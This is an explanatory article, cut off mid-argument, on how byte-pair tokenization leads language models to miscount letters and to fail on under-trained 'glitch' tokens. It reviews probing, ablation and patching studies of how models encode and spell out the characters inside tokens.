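# Letter Counting, Spelling and Glitch Tokens: How Tokenization Makes Language Models Fail

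## Tokens, embeddings and the tools for looking inside a model

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model receives only these numbers, so its input does not include the spelling of words. Users and researchers have blamed two different kinds of failure on this.

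A familiar failure is miscounting letters. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) records a typical case, in which a model was asked to work step by step and count the Rs in "Strawberry". The model spelled out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y correctly and then answered two. Such errors were never universal. In *CHARBENCH*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) found that on words of four to ten letters, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, counted a given letter correctly 89.45% of the time, and that seven models averaged 77.34%. None of the seven is newer than 2024, and Barolo already describes the strawberry error as something models did "until recently".

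Models can also fail to copy a string that is in the prompt. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) gave models prompts that repeat a string, so that the only sensible continuation is the same string again. Models give that continuation a high probability when the string is an ordinary token. But GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, gave less than 1% to " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with a space in front.

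### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method that repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new unit. In *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025) run it on the eleven-letter corpus "aaabdaaabac", starting with a vocabulary of a, b, c and d.

| Text so far | Length | Pair to merge | New token |
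|---|---|---|---|
| a a a b d a a a b a c | 11 | a + a | Z = "aa" |
| Z a b d Z a b a c | 9 | a + b | Y = "ab" |
| Z Y d Z Y a c | 7 | Z + Y | X = "aaab" |
| X d X a c | 5 | none repeats | |

The second merge is an arbitrary choice, because "Za" and "ab" both occur twice at that point and the algorithm needs a rule to break the tie. If it had merged "Za", the text would still have shrunk to five tokens, but the vocabulary would contain "aaa" instead of "ab".

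If the seven entries are numbered from 0 to 6 in the order they arose, the model receives the corpus as 6, 3, 6, 0, 2. The number 6 doesn't show that the token contains three a's and a b. The letter b can also appear under three different numbers: 1 when it stands alone, 5 inside "ab", and 6 inside "aaab". To split new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them. So "cab" becomes c + ab, but "aab" becomes aa + b, because the tokenizer merges the two a's first, leaving no single a to merge with the b.

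The compressed corpus no longer contains b, "aa" or "ab" as separate tokens, but all three remain in the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo note that every BPE tokenizer they tested keeps such intermediate tokens, including some junk tokens that almost no text uses.

Unlike the toy tokenizer, real tokenizers usually start from the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text, so they can encode any script or emoji. Before any merging, they also use a fixed pattern to split the text into word-like stretches, a step called pretokenization. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) explains that this stops tokens from running across several words and attaches each space to the word after it. Vocabularies therefore tend to hold the same word twice, once with a leading space and once without. *Say Anything but This* (2026) gives the example of "February", whose two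 versions have different numbers, so the model represents them differently.

The word "strawberry" shows how this affects letter counting. In the question "How many R's are in strawberry?", GPT-4o's tokenizer turns the word and the space before it into a single token, number 101830, according to the essay *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*. Without the space, the word becomes three tokens, as a commenter on the essay points out; in capitals, with the space, it becomes four. The three tokens are "st", "raw" and "berry", a split that *State Stream Transformer (SST)* reports as typical. The older GPT-4's tokenizer splits the word in different places, according to *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (legoktm, 2024).

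| String | Tokenizer | Tokens | Where the Rs are |
|---|---|---|---|
| " strawberry" | GPT-4o | " strawberry" | three in one token |
| "strawberry" | GPT-4o | "st", "raw", "berry" | none, one, two |
| "strawberry" | GPT-4 | "str", "aw", "berry" | one, none, two |

How a model splits a word depends on its tokenizer and on the characters around the word, so a description of the split is incomplete without both. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* warns that the company's models use different encodings. In retokenization, researchers deliberately give a model the same text split into different tokens from those its tokenizer would produce, and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

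Current systems still attach spaces to words. In September 2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) measured how a sentence's token count grows as characters are added, for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1. The space after a word merges into the next word's token. Digits appear to be grouped in threes from the start of a number, though counts alone cannot rule out boundaries that shift as the number lengthens. Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, uses one token per digit.

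### From a token number to a prediction

The model first looks up token 101830 in its embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry. The number 101830 only identifies the row. Each row is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the token's embedding. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the matrix has 50,257 rows. Karpathy and Turgutlu stress that these rows are ordinary trainable parameters. They start at more or less random values, and training adjusts them, along with all the other weights, to improve the model's predictions.

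That vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention lets a position in the text collect information from earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) processes each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that, leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this:

*x* ← *x* + attention(*x* and the vectors at earlier positions)
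*x* ← *x* + MLP(*x*)

The running sum *x* is called the residual stream. Barolo illustrates what it does with the word "bank", which starts with the same embedding in a sentence about a river as in one about a deposit, but has very different vectors after the last layer.

At the end the model has to turn *x* back into a token. The unembedding matrix also has one row per vocabulary entry, and the score, or logit, of token *v* is the dot product of its row *u*ᵥ with the final vector:

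logit(*v*) = *u*ᵥ · *x*

The model then exponentiates all the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To answer the strawberry question correctly, the model needs a final vector that scores higher with the row for "3" than with the row for "2". No step in this computation reads the characters in token 101830, so any information the model has about the Rs must come from weights learned in training, either in the token's embedding row or in the layers that act on it.

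Some models use one matrix for both jobs, so that a token's embedding and its unembedding row are the same vector. These are called tied embeddings, and they save many parameters. Google's Gemma models, which have a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, use them, and so does GPT-2. Llama 3 and many others keep two separate matrices. The difference matters for rare tokens. When the matrices are untied, a training step changes a token's input row only if the token occurs in that step's text, although weight decay, if used, also slowly shrinks the row towards zero. Every token's score enters the total at every prediction, so every step adjusts the output rows of tokens that were not the right answer to lower their scores, even if those tokens never occur in the training text. With tied embeddings, both kinds of update change the same row.

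A token can be that rare because developers usually build the tokenizer before the model and on different data. BPE builds the vocabulary by counting pairs, without gradient-based training, and the vocabulary must be final before the embedding matrix can be created. Counting also needs far less text than training the model does. Land and Bartolo say developers usually fit the tokenizer to a smaller dataset that is "ideally" representative of the model's training data. In practice, the dataset is often unrepresentative. Some developers instead reuse an existing tokenizer, as the makers of GPT-J and of Microsoft's Phi-2 did with GPT-2's. In either case, a string that was frequent in the tokenizer's data can be almost absent from the model's.

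### What the tools can establish

A model computes many vectors between the lookup and the final score, and nobody designed them. Researchers interpret these vectors mainly with five methods, which support conclusions of very different strength. Suppose a model answers "2" to the strawberry question, and someone wants to know whether the right number was ever represented inside it.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, here the letter count, from the model's internal vectors. They then test it on words that were not in its training data. If it succeeds, the vectors contain enough information to recover the count. This does not show that the model itself recovers the count, because the probe was trained separately to do so and the model's later layers may not use the vectors in the same way.

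Probe scores also mean little without a baseline. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) trained models with a special tokenizer that splits words into three-letter pieces, then probed for the characters in each piece. Accuracy was 50.1% on pieces that start a word, about what guessing would give. It was 80.3% on pieces from further inside a word, because the preceding letters restrict what can follow. With ordinary BPE, accuracy on word-initial tokens was 75.3%, about halfway between chance and a perfect score.

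The logit lens requires no extra training. The researcher applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as though the model stopped there, and reads off the highest-scoring tokens. This can show the layer at which "2" starts to score higher than "3". A count that does not appear among these tokens may still be in the vector, because early layers can hold information in a form that the unembedding does not decode. The ranking alone also does not identify which component caused a change.

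To test whether an internal vector affects a model's answer, researchers have to change it. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, say "strawberry" with its three Rs and "blueberry" with its two, and copies one internal vector from the first run into the second. If a model that had correctly answered "2" for blueberry now answers "3", the copied vector affects the answer. The vector may have encoded the count, or only the identity of the word, from which later layers computed the count.

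Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher sets a component's output to zero, or to its average value, and measures how the model's answer changes. If the right answer becomes less likely, the component was contributing to it, and if it becomes more likely, the component was suppressing it. Other components sometimes compensate for the missing one, so an ablation without effect does not show that the component was unused. Zeroing can also put the model into a state that never arose in training, so the resulting damage may not reveal the component's normal function.

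A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, such as words containing a double r. This can reveal properties nobody thought to probe for. But the rebuilt vector only approximates the original, a dictionary of a different size gives different features, and the label is a human guess. To show that the model relies on a feature, researchers still have to change it and check whether the output changes.

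The difference between what a probe can read and what a model uses matters for letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probed several models on letter counting and got accuracies above 80% in most layers. The correct count could be decoded from earlier layers even on questions that the model then answered wrongly. The paper concludes that the model encodes the answer but fails to carry it through to the output. The probes show that the model encodes the answer, if "encodes" means that a trained classifier can extract it. The claim that the model then fails to carry it through is causal and depends on evidence from interventions.

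### Letters hidden in good tokens, and tokens that are hardly trained

" Strawberry" is a common word, so its embedding has been updated many times, and a model can use the word well in a recipe or a poem. But the model's input doesn't include the word's letters, so it has to rely on whatever it learned about spelling in training. Researchers disagree about how much of the miscounting this explains. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), for example, attributes the problem mainly to the counting itself.

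GPT-J fails even to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", which takes no knowledge of letters. The model had so few chances to learn from this token that its embedding carries little useful information. Better spelling data would not fix this, just as more training text containing the word "strawberry" would not by itself put the word's letters into the input.

Two terms for this second family are easy to confuse, and Land and Bartolo use them almost interchangeably. An under-trained token is one that appeared rarely or never in the training data, which shows in the model's weights. A glitch token is one that makes a model fail at simple tasks such as repetition. Whether a token is either one depends on the model as well as the tokenizer. GPT-2, GPT-J and Phi-2 share a tokenizer, so all three have the token " SolidGoldMagikarp". It failed the repetition test in GPT-J and Phi-2, but is not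 among the confirmed failures in GPT-2, whose training data was closer to the tokenizer's. Tokens that look under-trained from their weights don't always cause failures. Land and Bartolo tested the 2% of each vocabulary that looked least trained, and typically between 5% and 50% of those tokens failed.

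## What a model knows about the letters in a token

A model receives " strawberry" as a single number, yet a large enough model can usually spell the word. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) calls this ability the "spelling miracle" and stresses how hard it is to infer a token's spelling only from how the token is used in text.

Knowing the letters in a token can mean four things. A model might know that "strawberry" contains an r (presence), that its third letter is an r (position), or that it is spelled s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y (the whole spelling). It might also be able to use any of these facts to answer a question.

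A model can be able to spell a word but unable to say whether it contains a given letter. In *Linear encoding of character level information in GPT-J*, MW and JB gave GPT-J a few solved examples and then asked it to answer Y or N to whether a word such as " peace" contains a given letter. GPT-J did little better than guessing and tended to answer Y to everything. Yet it could often spell the same words, or list their letters, accurately enough to show the right answer. MW and JB suspect that the number of steps explains the difference. When GPT-J spells a word, it runs once per letter and can read the letters it has already written, but it has to produce a Y or N in a single run.

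### What probes find in the embedding

A token's spelling is the same in every sentence, so the embedding, which is also the same in every sentence, is an obvious place to look for it. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a small character-level language model to write out a token's spelling from its embedding alone. For the token "cats" with embedding *e*, this speller estimates

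*P*(c | *e*) · *P*(a | *e*, c) · *P*(t | *e*, c, a) · *P*(s | *e*, c, a, t)

The researchers trained a model to spell tokens from their embeddings, using 32,000 vocabulary entries, and tested it on 1,000 others, averaging the results over ten such splits. It spelled 32.9% of the unseen tokens perfectly from GPT-2 Medium's embeddings and 31.8% from those of RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 Facebook model. Given random vectors instead of embeddings, it spelled none correctly.

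Some of this success came from similar tokens in the training set. A speller that has seen "dog" in training can guess "dogs" from the similarity of the two vectors. When Itzhak and Levy removed the 20 tokens most similar to each test token from the training set, the scores fell to 17.9% and 18.2%. When they also removed every token that shared a dictionary form with a test token, the scores fell slightly further, to 16.5% and 17.7%. In this hardest setting, the speller wrote "Redd" for "Reed", "metrys" for "metals" and "Mathinge" for "Memory". Most of its errors overlapped heavily with the right answer, often at the beginning of the word.

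A low score doesn't prove that the letters are missing from the vector, as another of their tests shows. CharacterBERT is a model that computes each word's embedding from its characters, so the letters certainly go in. With similar words removed from the training set, the speller still got only 12.9% of CharacterBERT's words right, against 9.6% for the smaller RoBERTa-Base, which never receives characters. The probe's own limits therefore hold down the scores. (Itzhak and Levy also tried starting a model's training from embeddings that already contained the spelling and saw no lasting gain, although *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports consistent gains from its own way of adding it.)

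Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, instead trained 26 classifiers, one per letter, to decide from a token's embedding whether the token contains that letter. Half the tokens in each dataset contained the letter, and forms of the same word never appeared in both the training and the test set. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed letters and false alarms, was 93.7 for GPT-J and 84.3 for GPT-2, compared with about 50 for random vectors. The result also held for other alphabets. In a multilingual model, the scores ranged from 76.4 for Arabic script to 81.4 for Cyrillic.

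These English figures are too high. Sato and Sasano point out in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* that the headline scores seem to be for the letter z alone. Kaushal and Mahowald describe them as averages over all 26 letters, but they also put the vowels between 83 and 86, and MW and JB read the range in the same chart as about 83 to 94. With those scores, the average cannot be 93.7.

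The second problem is token length. A ten-letter token is much more likely to contain an e than a three-letter token, and embeddings carry information about length. A classifier can therefore beat chance by predicting that long tokens contain the letter. Sato and Sasano repeated the test with all letters included, first without correcting for length and then with equally long tokens in the groups with and without the letter.

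| Model | Headline F1 (2022) | Accuracy, lengths not matched | Accuracy, lengths matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.7 | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-2 | 84.3 | 79.4% | 75.5% |
| BERT-base-uncased | 77.5 | 69.1% | 67.1% |

Chance is 50% in both accuracy columns, so the corrected scores still show that the embeddings carry information about letters. GPT-J's embeddings carry a lot, but a classifier that gets about one question in six wrong could not reliably list all of a token's letters.

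The early studies differ on whether frequent tokens are easier. Itzhak and Levy's speller did better on them, while Kaushal and Mahowald's classifiers did, if anything, slightly worse. The two probes test different properties on different models. Frequent tokens also tend to be short, and Itzhak and Levy say they cannot tell whether frequency or length matters more.

### Evidence that GPT-J uses the first letter

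Kaushal and Mahowald's classifiers were small neural networks, which can combine the numbers in a vector in complicated ways. MW and JB found that linear probes do almost as well on GPT-J. A linear probe is a direction in the embedding space, and it classifies a token by how far the token's vector points in that direction. They trained one probe for each first letter, then predicted a token's first letter by picking the probe whose direction made the smallest angle with the token's embedding. These predictions were right for about 98.7% of tokens. When prompted to give the first letter, GPT-J was right for about 96.7%. The probe figure may be too high, because MW and JB seem to have scored their probes on all 46,893 alphabetic tokens, including those used for training.

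A direction can also be removed, which makes it possible to test whether the model uses it. If *p* is the first-letter direction for P, scaled to length 1, the part of an embedding *e* that lies along *p* can be subtracted:

*e*′ = *e* − (*e* · *p*) *p*

The new vector has no component along *p*. MW and JB made this change to the embeddings of more than 1,000 tokens, using the direction for each token's first letter, and fed the altered embeddings to GPT-J. The model still gave the right first letter about 94.5% of the time.

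The edit might fail even if GPT-J relies on these directions. For the token " Meg", M is the only one of the 26 letter directions with a positive similarity to the embedding. The subtraction lowers that similarity to zero, but the other 25 are negative, so M would still rank first if GPT-J compares the letters with one another. In about three quarters of all tokens, the correct direction remained the closest after the subtraction.

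Subtracting more than the whole component should then change the answer. *Mapping the semantic void* reports that subtracting a suitably scaled vector along the first-letter direction reliably makes GPT-J give a different first letter. Unlike the probe results alone, this is causal evidence that the model uses this part of the embedding. The experiment covers only the first letter, in one older model.

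### How a model learns letters it never sees

Sato and Sasano trained small models from scratch to find out where a model's information about letters comes from. Their main model was nanoGPT, a 12-layer GPT-2-style model, and their data was a ten-billion-token sample of web text. They made two altered copies of the text. In one, they replaced every vocabulary item with a fixed random string, so "she dreams she is dreaming" became "wij gkaswd wij dj qwdmfans". This preserved the grammar and word patterns, but related words such as "dreams" and "dreaming" no longer looked alike. In the other copy, they replaced each letter at random every time it occurred, so "she" became "xwe" the first time and "dmj" the next.

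They trained a model on each version and probed its embeddings for letter presence, with lengths matched. They then repeated this with models that treat each whole word as one token instead of using BPE.

| Training text | BPE tokens | Whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Fixed random strings for vocabulary items | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Random letters | 58.2% | 50.0% |

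In the whole-word column, the model gets only normal text, never the letters inside a word, so it has to learn about letters from links between spelling and use. English has many such links. Kaushal and Mahowald note that about 12% of English words contain a y but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that has learned which words are adverbs can predict a y without any information about spelling. Their y-classifier was most confident about the tokens "lly", " selectively", " subtly" and " mechanically".

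This kind of guessing explains only part of the result. Kaushal and Mahowald trained classifiers on grammatical information alone, such as parts of speech and types of name, and the best one reached an F1 of 61.2, far below the scores of classifiers trained on GPT-J's embeddings. Sato and Sasano found that stripping endings such as -s and -ed from the training text lowered accuracy by 3.0 points. Some word beginnings are also associated with a meaning, as in "slip", "slide" and "slope". When Sato and Sasano kept tokens with the same letter before the target letter from appearing in both the training and test sets, accuracy fell by 3.9 points.

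In the BPE column, the probe reached 58.2% on random letters. This is surprising because random letters have no spelling rules or meanings, so a probe should do no better than 50%. The extra information comes from the tokenizer. It splits text according to the letters, which means the order of the tokens carries some information about them.

Sato and Sasano use the example string "_abcd", where the underscore stands for a space. If the tokenizer's ranked list of merges contains both b + c and c + d, how the string is split depends on which merge ranks higher.

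| Step | b + c ranks higher | c + d ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Separate characters | _ , a , b , c , d | _ , a , b , c , d |
| Merge _ + a | _a , b , c , d | _a , b , c , d |
| Merge the higher-ranked pair | _a , bc , d | _a , b , cd |
| Merge what still fits | _a , bcd | _ab , cd |

In the middle column, b + c outranks every other merge that involves a b or a c. The tokenizer therefore joins those two letters whenever they meet inside a word, so a token that ends in b never comes directly before a token of the same word that starts with c. The model receives only token numbers, but over billions of tokens it can learn that numbers in one group (the tokens ending in b) never precede numbers in another (the tokens starting with c). Training tends to give tokens with similar neighbours similar vectors, so the vectors of tokens that share a letter come to have a common feature that a probe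 can detect.

To check this explanation, Sato and Sasano built a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 36,556 entries: every string of one to three lowercase letters, with and without a leading space. On random letters, the probe scored 62.4%. They then replaced every token in the training data with a random token of the same length, keeping only the leading spaces. The merges then no longer affected which tokens were neighbours, and accuracy dropped to 50.1%, which is chance.

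The pattern within tokens also fits this explanation. In three-letter tokens from inside a word, the probe detected the first letter with 73.8% accuracy and the third with 72.5%, but the middle letter with only 61.2%. The outer letters are next to a token boundary, where the merge order determines what can appear on the other side.

Real text has further sources of information that random letters lack. English spelling restricts which letters can follow which. That is why probes reached 80.3% on pieces from inside words when Sato and Sasano trained a model on normal text cut into three-letter pieces, without any merges. The same word also turns up in many different splits. Kaushal and Mahowald list some for "dictionary" in the GPT tokenizer:

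| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| " dictionary" | " dictionary" |
| "dictionary" | "d", "ictionary" |
| " dictionaries" | " diction", "aries" |
| "dicionary" (misspelled) | "d", "icion", "ary" |

They estimate that a long word, counting its inflected forms and misspellings, is split into tokens in over 200 different ways in a large text collection. A model could learn separately that each of these sequences means roughly the same thing, but learning which letters each token contains would cover all of them, including splits absent from its training data. To test this idea, they trained simple word vectors on text with some of the words split at random. Splitting 5% of words raised the probe's F1 from 63.2 to 66.0. At 50% it fell to 62.3, probably because each token then appeared too rarely in their small dataset.

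The models in these experiments are small, and Sato and Sasano say it is unclear which cues larger models rely on. They also couldn't rule out that the normal web text contained word lists or spelling rules, which would teach letters directly. Large models are trained on far more text of that kind, so indirect traces may matter less for them than for nanoGPT.

The probe of nanoGPT's embeddings was much less accurate on longer tokens. Its accuracy was 80.4% on tokens of up to three letters but only 62.3% on tokens of seven or more, which made up 42.7% of the vocabulary. A ten-letter token such as " strawberry" falls in this longest group, where the probe was least accurate.

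### How a model spells out a token

If embeddings carry only part of the spelling, a model that spells well must get the rest from somewhere else. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) traced how spelling works in four models of about seven billion parameters: Meta's Llama-3-8B, Google's Gemma-7B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and the open model Amber. They used only single tokens that begin a word and have at least five lowercase letters, and excluded words made of several tokens because a final token such as "s" would reveal its letter.

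The first test was whether the models could spell at all. The prompt contained three examples, such as "hello : h e l l o", followed by a new token. Llama-3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens without a mistake, and Amber spelled 58.86%. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later letter but stayed above 70% up to the fifth.

Hiraoka and Inui next trained probes on the embeddings, one for each of the first five letter positions. For Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time. The probes' accuracy fell steadily for later positions, while the models' own accuracy fell much less. Probes on Amber's embeddings did poorly even on the first letter. Amber has by far the smallest vocabulary, 32,000 tokens, which gave its probes fewer training examples, but Hiraoka and Inui doubt that this explains the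 result, because probes on Amber's later layers worked reasonably well.

Hiraoka and Inui then probed successive layers. To predict the third letter of "token", they used the internal vector at the last position of "token : t o", where the model is about to write "k". In most of the models, accuracy rose in the early layers, fell in the middle and then climbed sharply. They call the layer with the sharpest climb the "breakthrough" layer. In Llama-3-8B, it is about 45% of the way through the network. By the final layers, the probes were almost perfectly accurate for the models that spell well.

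The near-perfect scores in the final layers mean less than they seem to, because the vector there has to produce the next token, which is the letter the probe is looking for. Any model that spells correctly will therefore score well. Probes in the upper layers also have an advantage over probes on the embeddings, because the vectors they read can carry information about the letters already written. After "t o k", for example, "e" is a fairly good guess. The layer where scores start to rise is more informative, because it indicates when the model starts to compute the letter.

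To find the parts of the network responsible, Hiraoka and Inui scored individual neurons in the MLP layers. They raised a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value *w̄* in 20 steps and estimated how much the probability *P* of the correct letter changed along the way:

score = (*w̄* / 20) · Σ ∂*P*/∂*w*, summed over the activations *w* = *w̄*/20, 2*w̄*/20, …, *w̄*

A neuron counted as important for a letter position if it was among the top 1% for at least 75% of 1,000 tokens. These neurons clustered around the middle of the network and near the end. Neurons for the first letter were mostly in the middle, and neurons for later letters were mostly near the end. More neurons were specific to the first letter than to any other position.

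They also ran an ablation on Llama-3-8B, switching off the 100 most influential neurons for each position. Accuracy fell modestly for the first two letters and considerably more from the third letter on, which supports the idea that later letters depend on processing in the layers as well as on the embedding. Some of the drop may come from general damage, however, because they compared the result with the intact model and not with a model that had lost 100 random neurons.

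Finally, Hiraoka and Inui measured how strongly each layer attends to the token being spelled. This attention was strongest in the breakthrough layer in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but not in Amber. A plausible explanation is that the earlier layers identify the task as spelling, and attention then moves information about the token to the position where the next letter is predicted. They did not block this attention to see whether spelling fails.

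### Why the studies seem to contradict each other

Itzhak and Levy conclude that embeddings contain a surprising amount of spelling, and Hiraoka and Inui write in a section heading that embeddings "do not know characters", but their measurements are compatible.

| Study | What the probe predicts from the embedding | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itzhak and Levy | whole spelling | 32.9% of tokens (GPT-2 Medium) | 0% from random vectors |
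| Sato and Sasano | whether a letter is present | 84.0% (GPT-J) | 50% by chance |
| MW and JB | first letter | about 98.7% (GPT-J) | 96.7% for the model's own answers |
| Hiraoka and Inui | letter at positions one to five | over 80% for the first letter in three of four models, then falling | the model's own spelling, 94.41% of tokens for Llama-3-8B |

Studies disagree partly because they test different properties. A whole spelling is right only if every letter is right. A probe that identified each letter correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would correctly spell about 33% of five-letter tokens. The same embeddings can therefore produce good scores on single letters and poor scores on whole spellings.

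The studies also use different baselines. Itzhak and Levy compared their speller with one that reads random vectors. That one spelled almost nothing, so spelling a third of the vocabulary correctly is a lot by comparison. Hiraoka and Inui compared theirs with what the models can spell, which is far more than the embeddings reveal. Their phrase "do not know characters" is too strong, as their own result for the first letter shows. Elsewhere they say more carefully that embeddings do not fully encode the letters.

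Each token has a different embedding, so a model can also use the embedding to retrieve a memorised spelling from the weights of its later layers. A probe can't do this for tokens it has never seen, so it succeeds on them only if the letters follow a regular pattern across the whole vocabulary. The weak results for later letters show that these probes found no strong pattern of this kind in the embeddings, but the model may still have memorised those letters.

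The results also depend on which position in the text is read. Hiraoka and Inui read the upper layers at the point where the next letter is about to appear, not at the token being spelled. Low accuracy in the middle layers could therefore mean that the model has not yet computed the letter, or that the information is still at the original token and attention has not yet moved it. *SubTokenTest* (2026) used probes on the last token of a word in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict how often each letter occurs. The probes improved sharply within the first two or three layers, far earlier than a breakthrough near the middle of the network, which suggests that part of the delay comes from moving the information.

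### Answering a question about a letter

A model that can spell a word may still be unable to answer a question about it in one step, as was the case with GPT-J. Ciaccio, Sartor and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Beyond the Spelling Miracle*, using the Pythia models, an open family that shares one tokenizer. They asked the models whether a word contains a given string of one to six letters, and marked whether the string was supposed to be at the start or the end. They first trained the models briefly on examples from 200 words to make sure the models understood the format, then tested them on more than a million questions about other words. They excluded cases where the string was itself one of the word's tokens, because a model can answer those by matching tokens.

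The largest model, with one billion parameters, recognised first letters much better than later ones. For single letters in words without prefixes or suffixes, its F1 was 0.97 at the start, 0.77 in the middle and 0.79 at the end. In words built from meaningful parts, it also recognised those parts, such as "dis" in "dislike", better than meaningless ones such as "sl", with overall scores of 0.91 and 0.81. All three Rs in "strawberry" are in the middle of the word, at positions three, eight and nine, and none of them is a meaningful part.

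The closest work to a replication on newer models is *Character Information in Language Models* by Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026). They tested 16 open models from seven families, including Qwen3, Llama 3 and Phi-4, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To separate what a model stores with a word from what it produces when asked, they trained linear probes in two places. The first was on the word's own tokens in a sentence that doesn't prompt for a letter, 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' The second was at the end of a prompt such as 'The last letter of the word "cat" is', where the model is about to answer.

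They also set a stricter baseline than chance. Someone who knows a word's length and which letters it contains, but not their order, can guess the last letter more than half the time. The table gives accuracies averaged over the 16 models, which were prompted without worked examples.

| Property | Guess from length and set of letters | Word's own tokens, no question | Answer position, after the question |
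|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 45.7% | 96.5% | 99.4% |
| Last letter | 54.7% | 86.1% | 90.3% |
| Most frequent letter | 44.2% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

The word's own tokens beat the baseline for all three properties in every model. Roughly three quarters of this advantage was already present in the embedding for the last letter and the most frequent letter, and a little over half for the first letter. This confirms on newer models that embeddings contain information about letters and that later layers add to it.

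The result for the last letter may overstate what the vector encodes, because Acharya and colleagues kept the test words out of the training set but not the tokens that make them up. If a test word ends in the token "ing" and that token also appeared in training words, the probe can answer g without reading any letters from the vector. Hiraoka and Inui's single-token test avoids this problem, which may be one reason its results are less favourable for letters after the first.

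Larger models did not reliably store more information about a word's letters at the word itself. They did have more at the answer position, but only in the second half of the network. For the last letter, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had less information at the answer position than at the word, while the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 had more. About 70% of the effect of asking for the last letter was specific to that question, since asking a different question about the word's letters added almost nothing.

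Acharya and colleagues leave open what produces this late information. The model may compute it, combine it from several tokens, or only convert it into a form that a linear probe can read. They did not alter any internal vectors, so they cannot say whether the models use what the probes found. In the largest models, though, with three worked examples in the prompt, the probe for the last letter was right 99 to 100% of the time, and the models' own answers were about one percentage point less accurate. In the smallest models the gap was about 42 points.

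Questions about letters inside the word remained harder. For questions about which letter comes immediately before another, the probe at the answer position beat the baseline in only 8 of the 16 models, even with three examples in the prompt.

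## Where the letter count goes wrong inside the model

A model that answers a letter question directly, without writing anything down first, has to get from token numbers to a digit in a single run through its layers. That takes five steps. For "strawberry", split into "st", "raw" and "berry", they look like this:

| Step | Task | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recover the letters in each token | s-t, r-a-w, b-e-r-r-y |
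| 2 | Compare them with the letter in the question | 0, 1 and 2 matches |
| 3 | Add up the matches across tokens | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 4 | Carry the total to the position where the answer comes next | from "berry" to the end of the prompt |
| 5 | Turn the total into output | "3" scores higher than "1" and "2" |

A model could also take a shortcut, such as recalling a memorised answer for a well-known word, but the list makes it easier to locate a failure. Step 1 can't be the whole problem, because Llama-3-8B can spell most single-token words, and the model in the opening example wrote out all ten letters of "strawberry" before it answered "two".

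### How far the count gets

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues looked for the step at which letter counting fails in open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with two to nine billion parameters. They built 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with the correct answers split equally among 1, 2 and 3. They took the most probable next token as the model's answer. The models did little better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time.

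The models hardly seemed to count. Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" to almost everything, and the Gemma models behaved similarly. Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers about evenly over the three numbers, regardless of the word. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a base model into an assistant, led most models to alternate between "1" and "2", but accuracy stayed around 40%.

The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the count, with a separate set of probes for each letter. The training words came from Wiktionary, with 1,000 words for each count from zero upwards, as long as there were enough words. No word in the test set had appeared in training. For Qwen2.5-3B, they compared three positions:

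| Where the probe reads | Accuracy | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A single token | above 90% in the first layers | matches in that token |
| The last token of the word | above 80% | matches in the whole word |
| The last token of the prompt | below 80% | matches in the whole word |

The largest drop comes at step 4, between the end of the word and the end of the prompt. Datta and colleagues describe it as a moderate loss of information. But even at the end of the prompt, the probes were far more accurate than the model's own answers, so they attribute most of the failure to step 5.

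### What a letter probe can work out for itself

That conclusion assumes that the probes found a finished count. A linear probe computes weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, so it can do some of the counting itself. Suppose the vector at the end of "strawberry" contains three separate numbers, which are 1 if the third, eighth and ninth letters respectively are r, and 0 if they are not. A probe that gives each of them a weight of 1 gets

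1 · 1 + 1 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 3

even if no part of the model ever adds them. The vector would contain the result of step 1, and the probe would do step 3.

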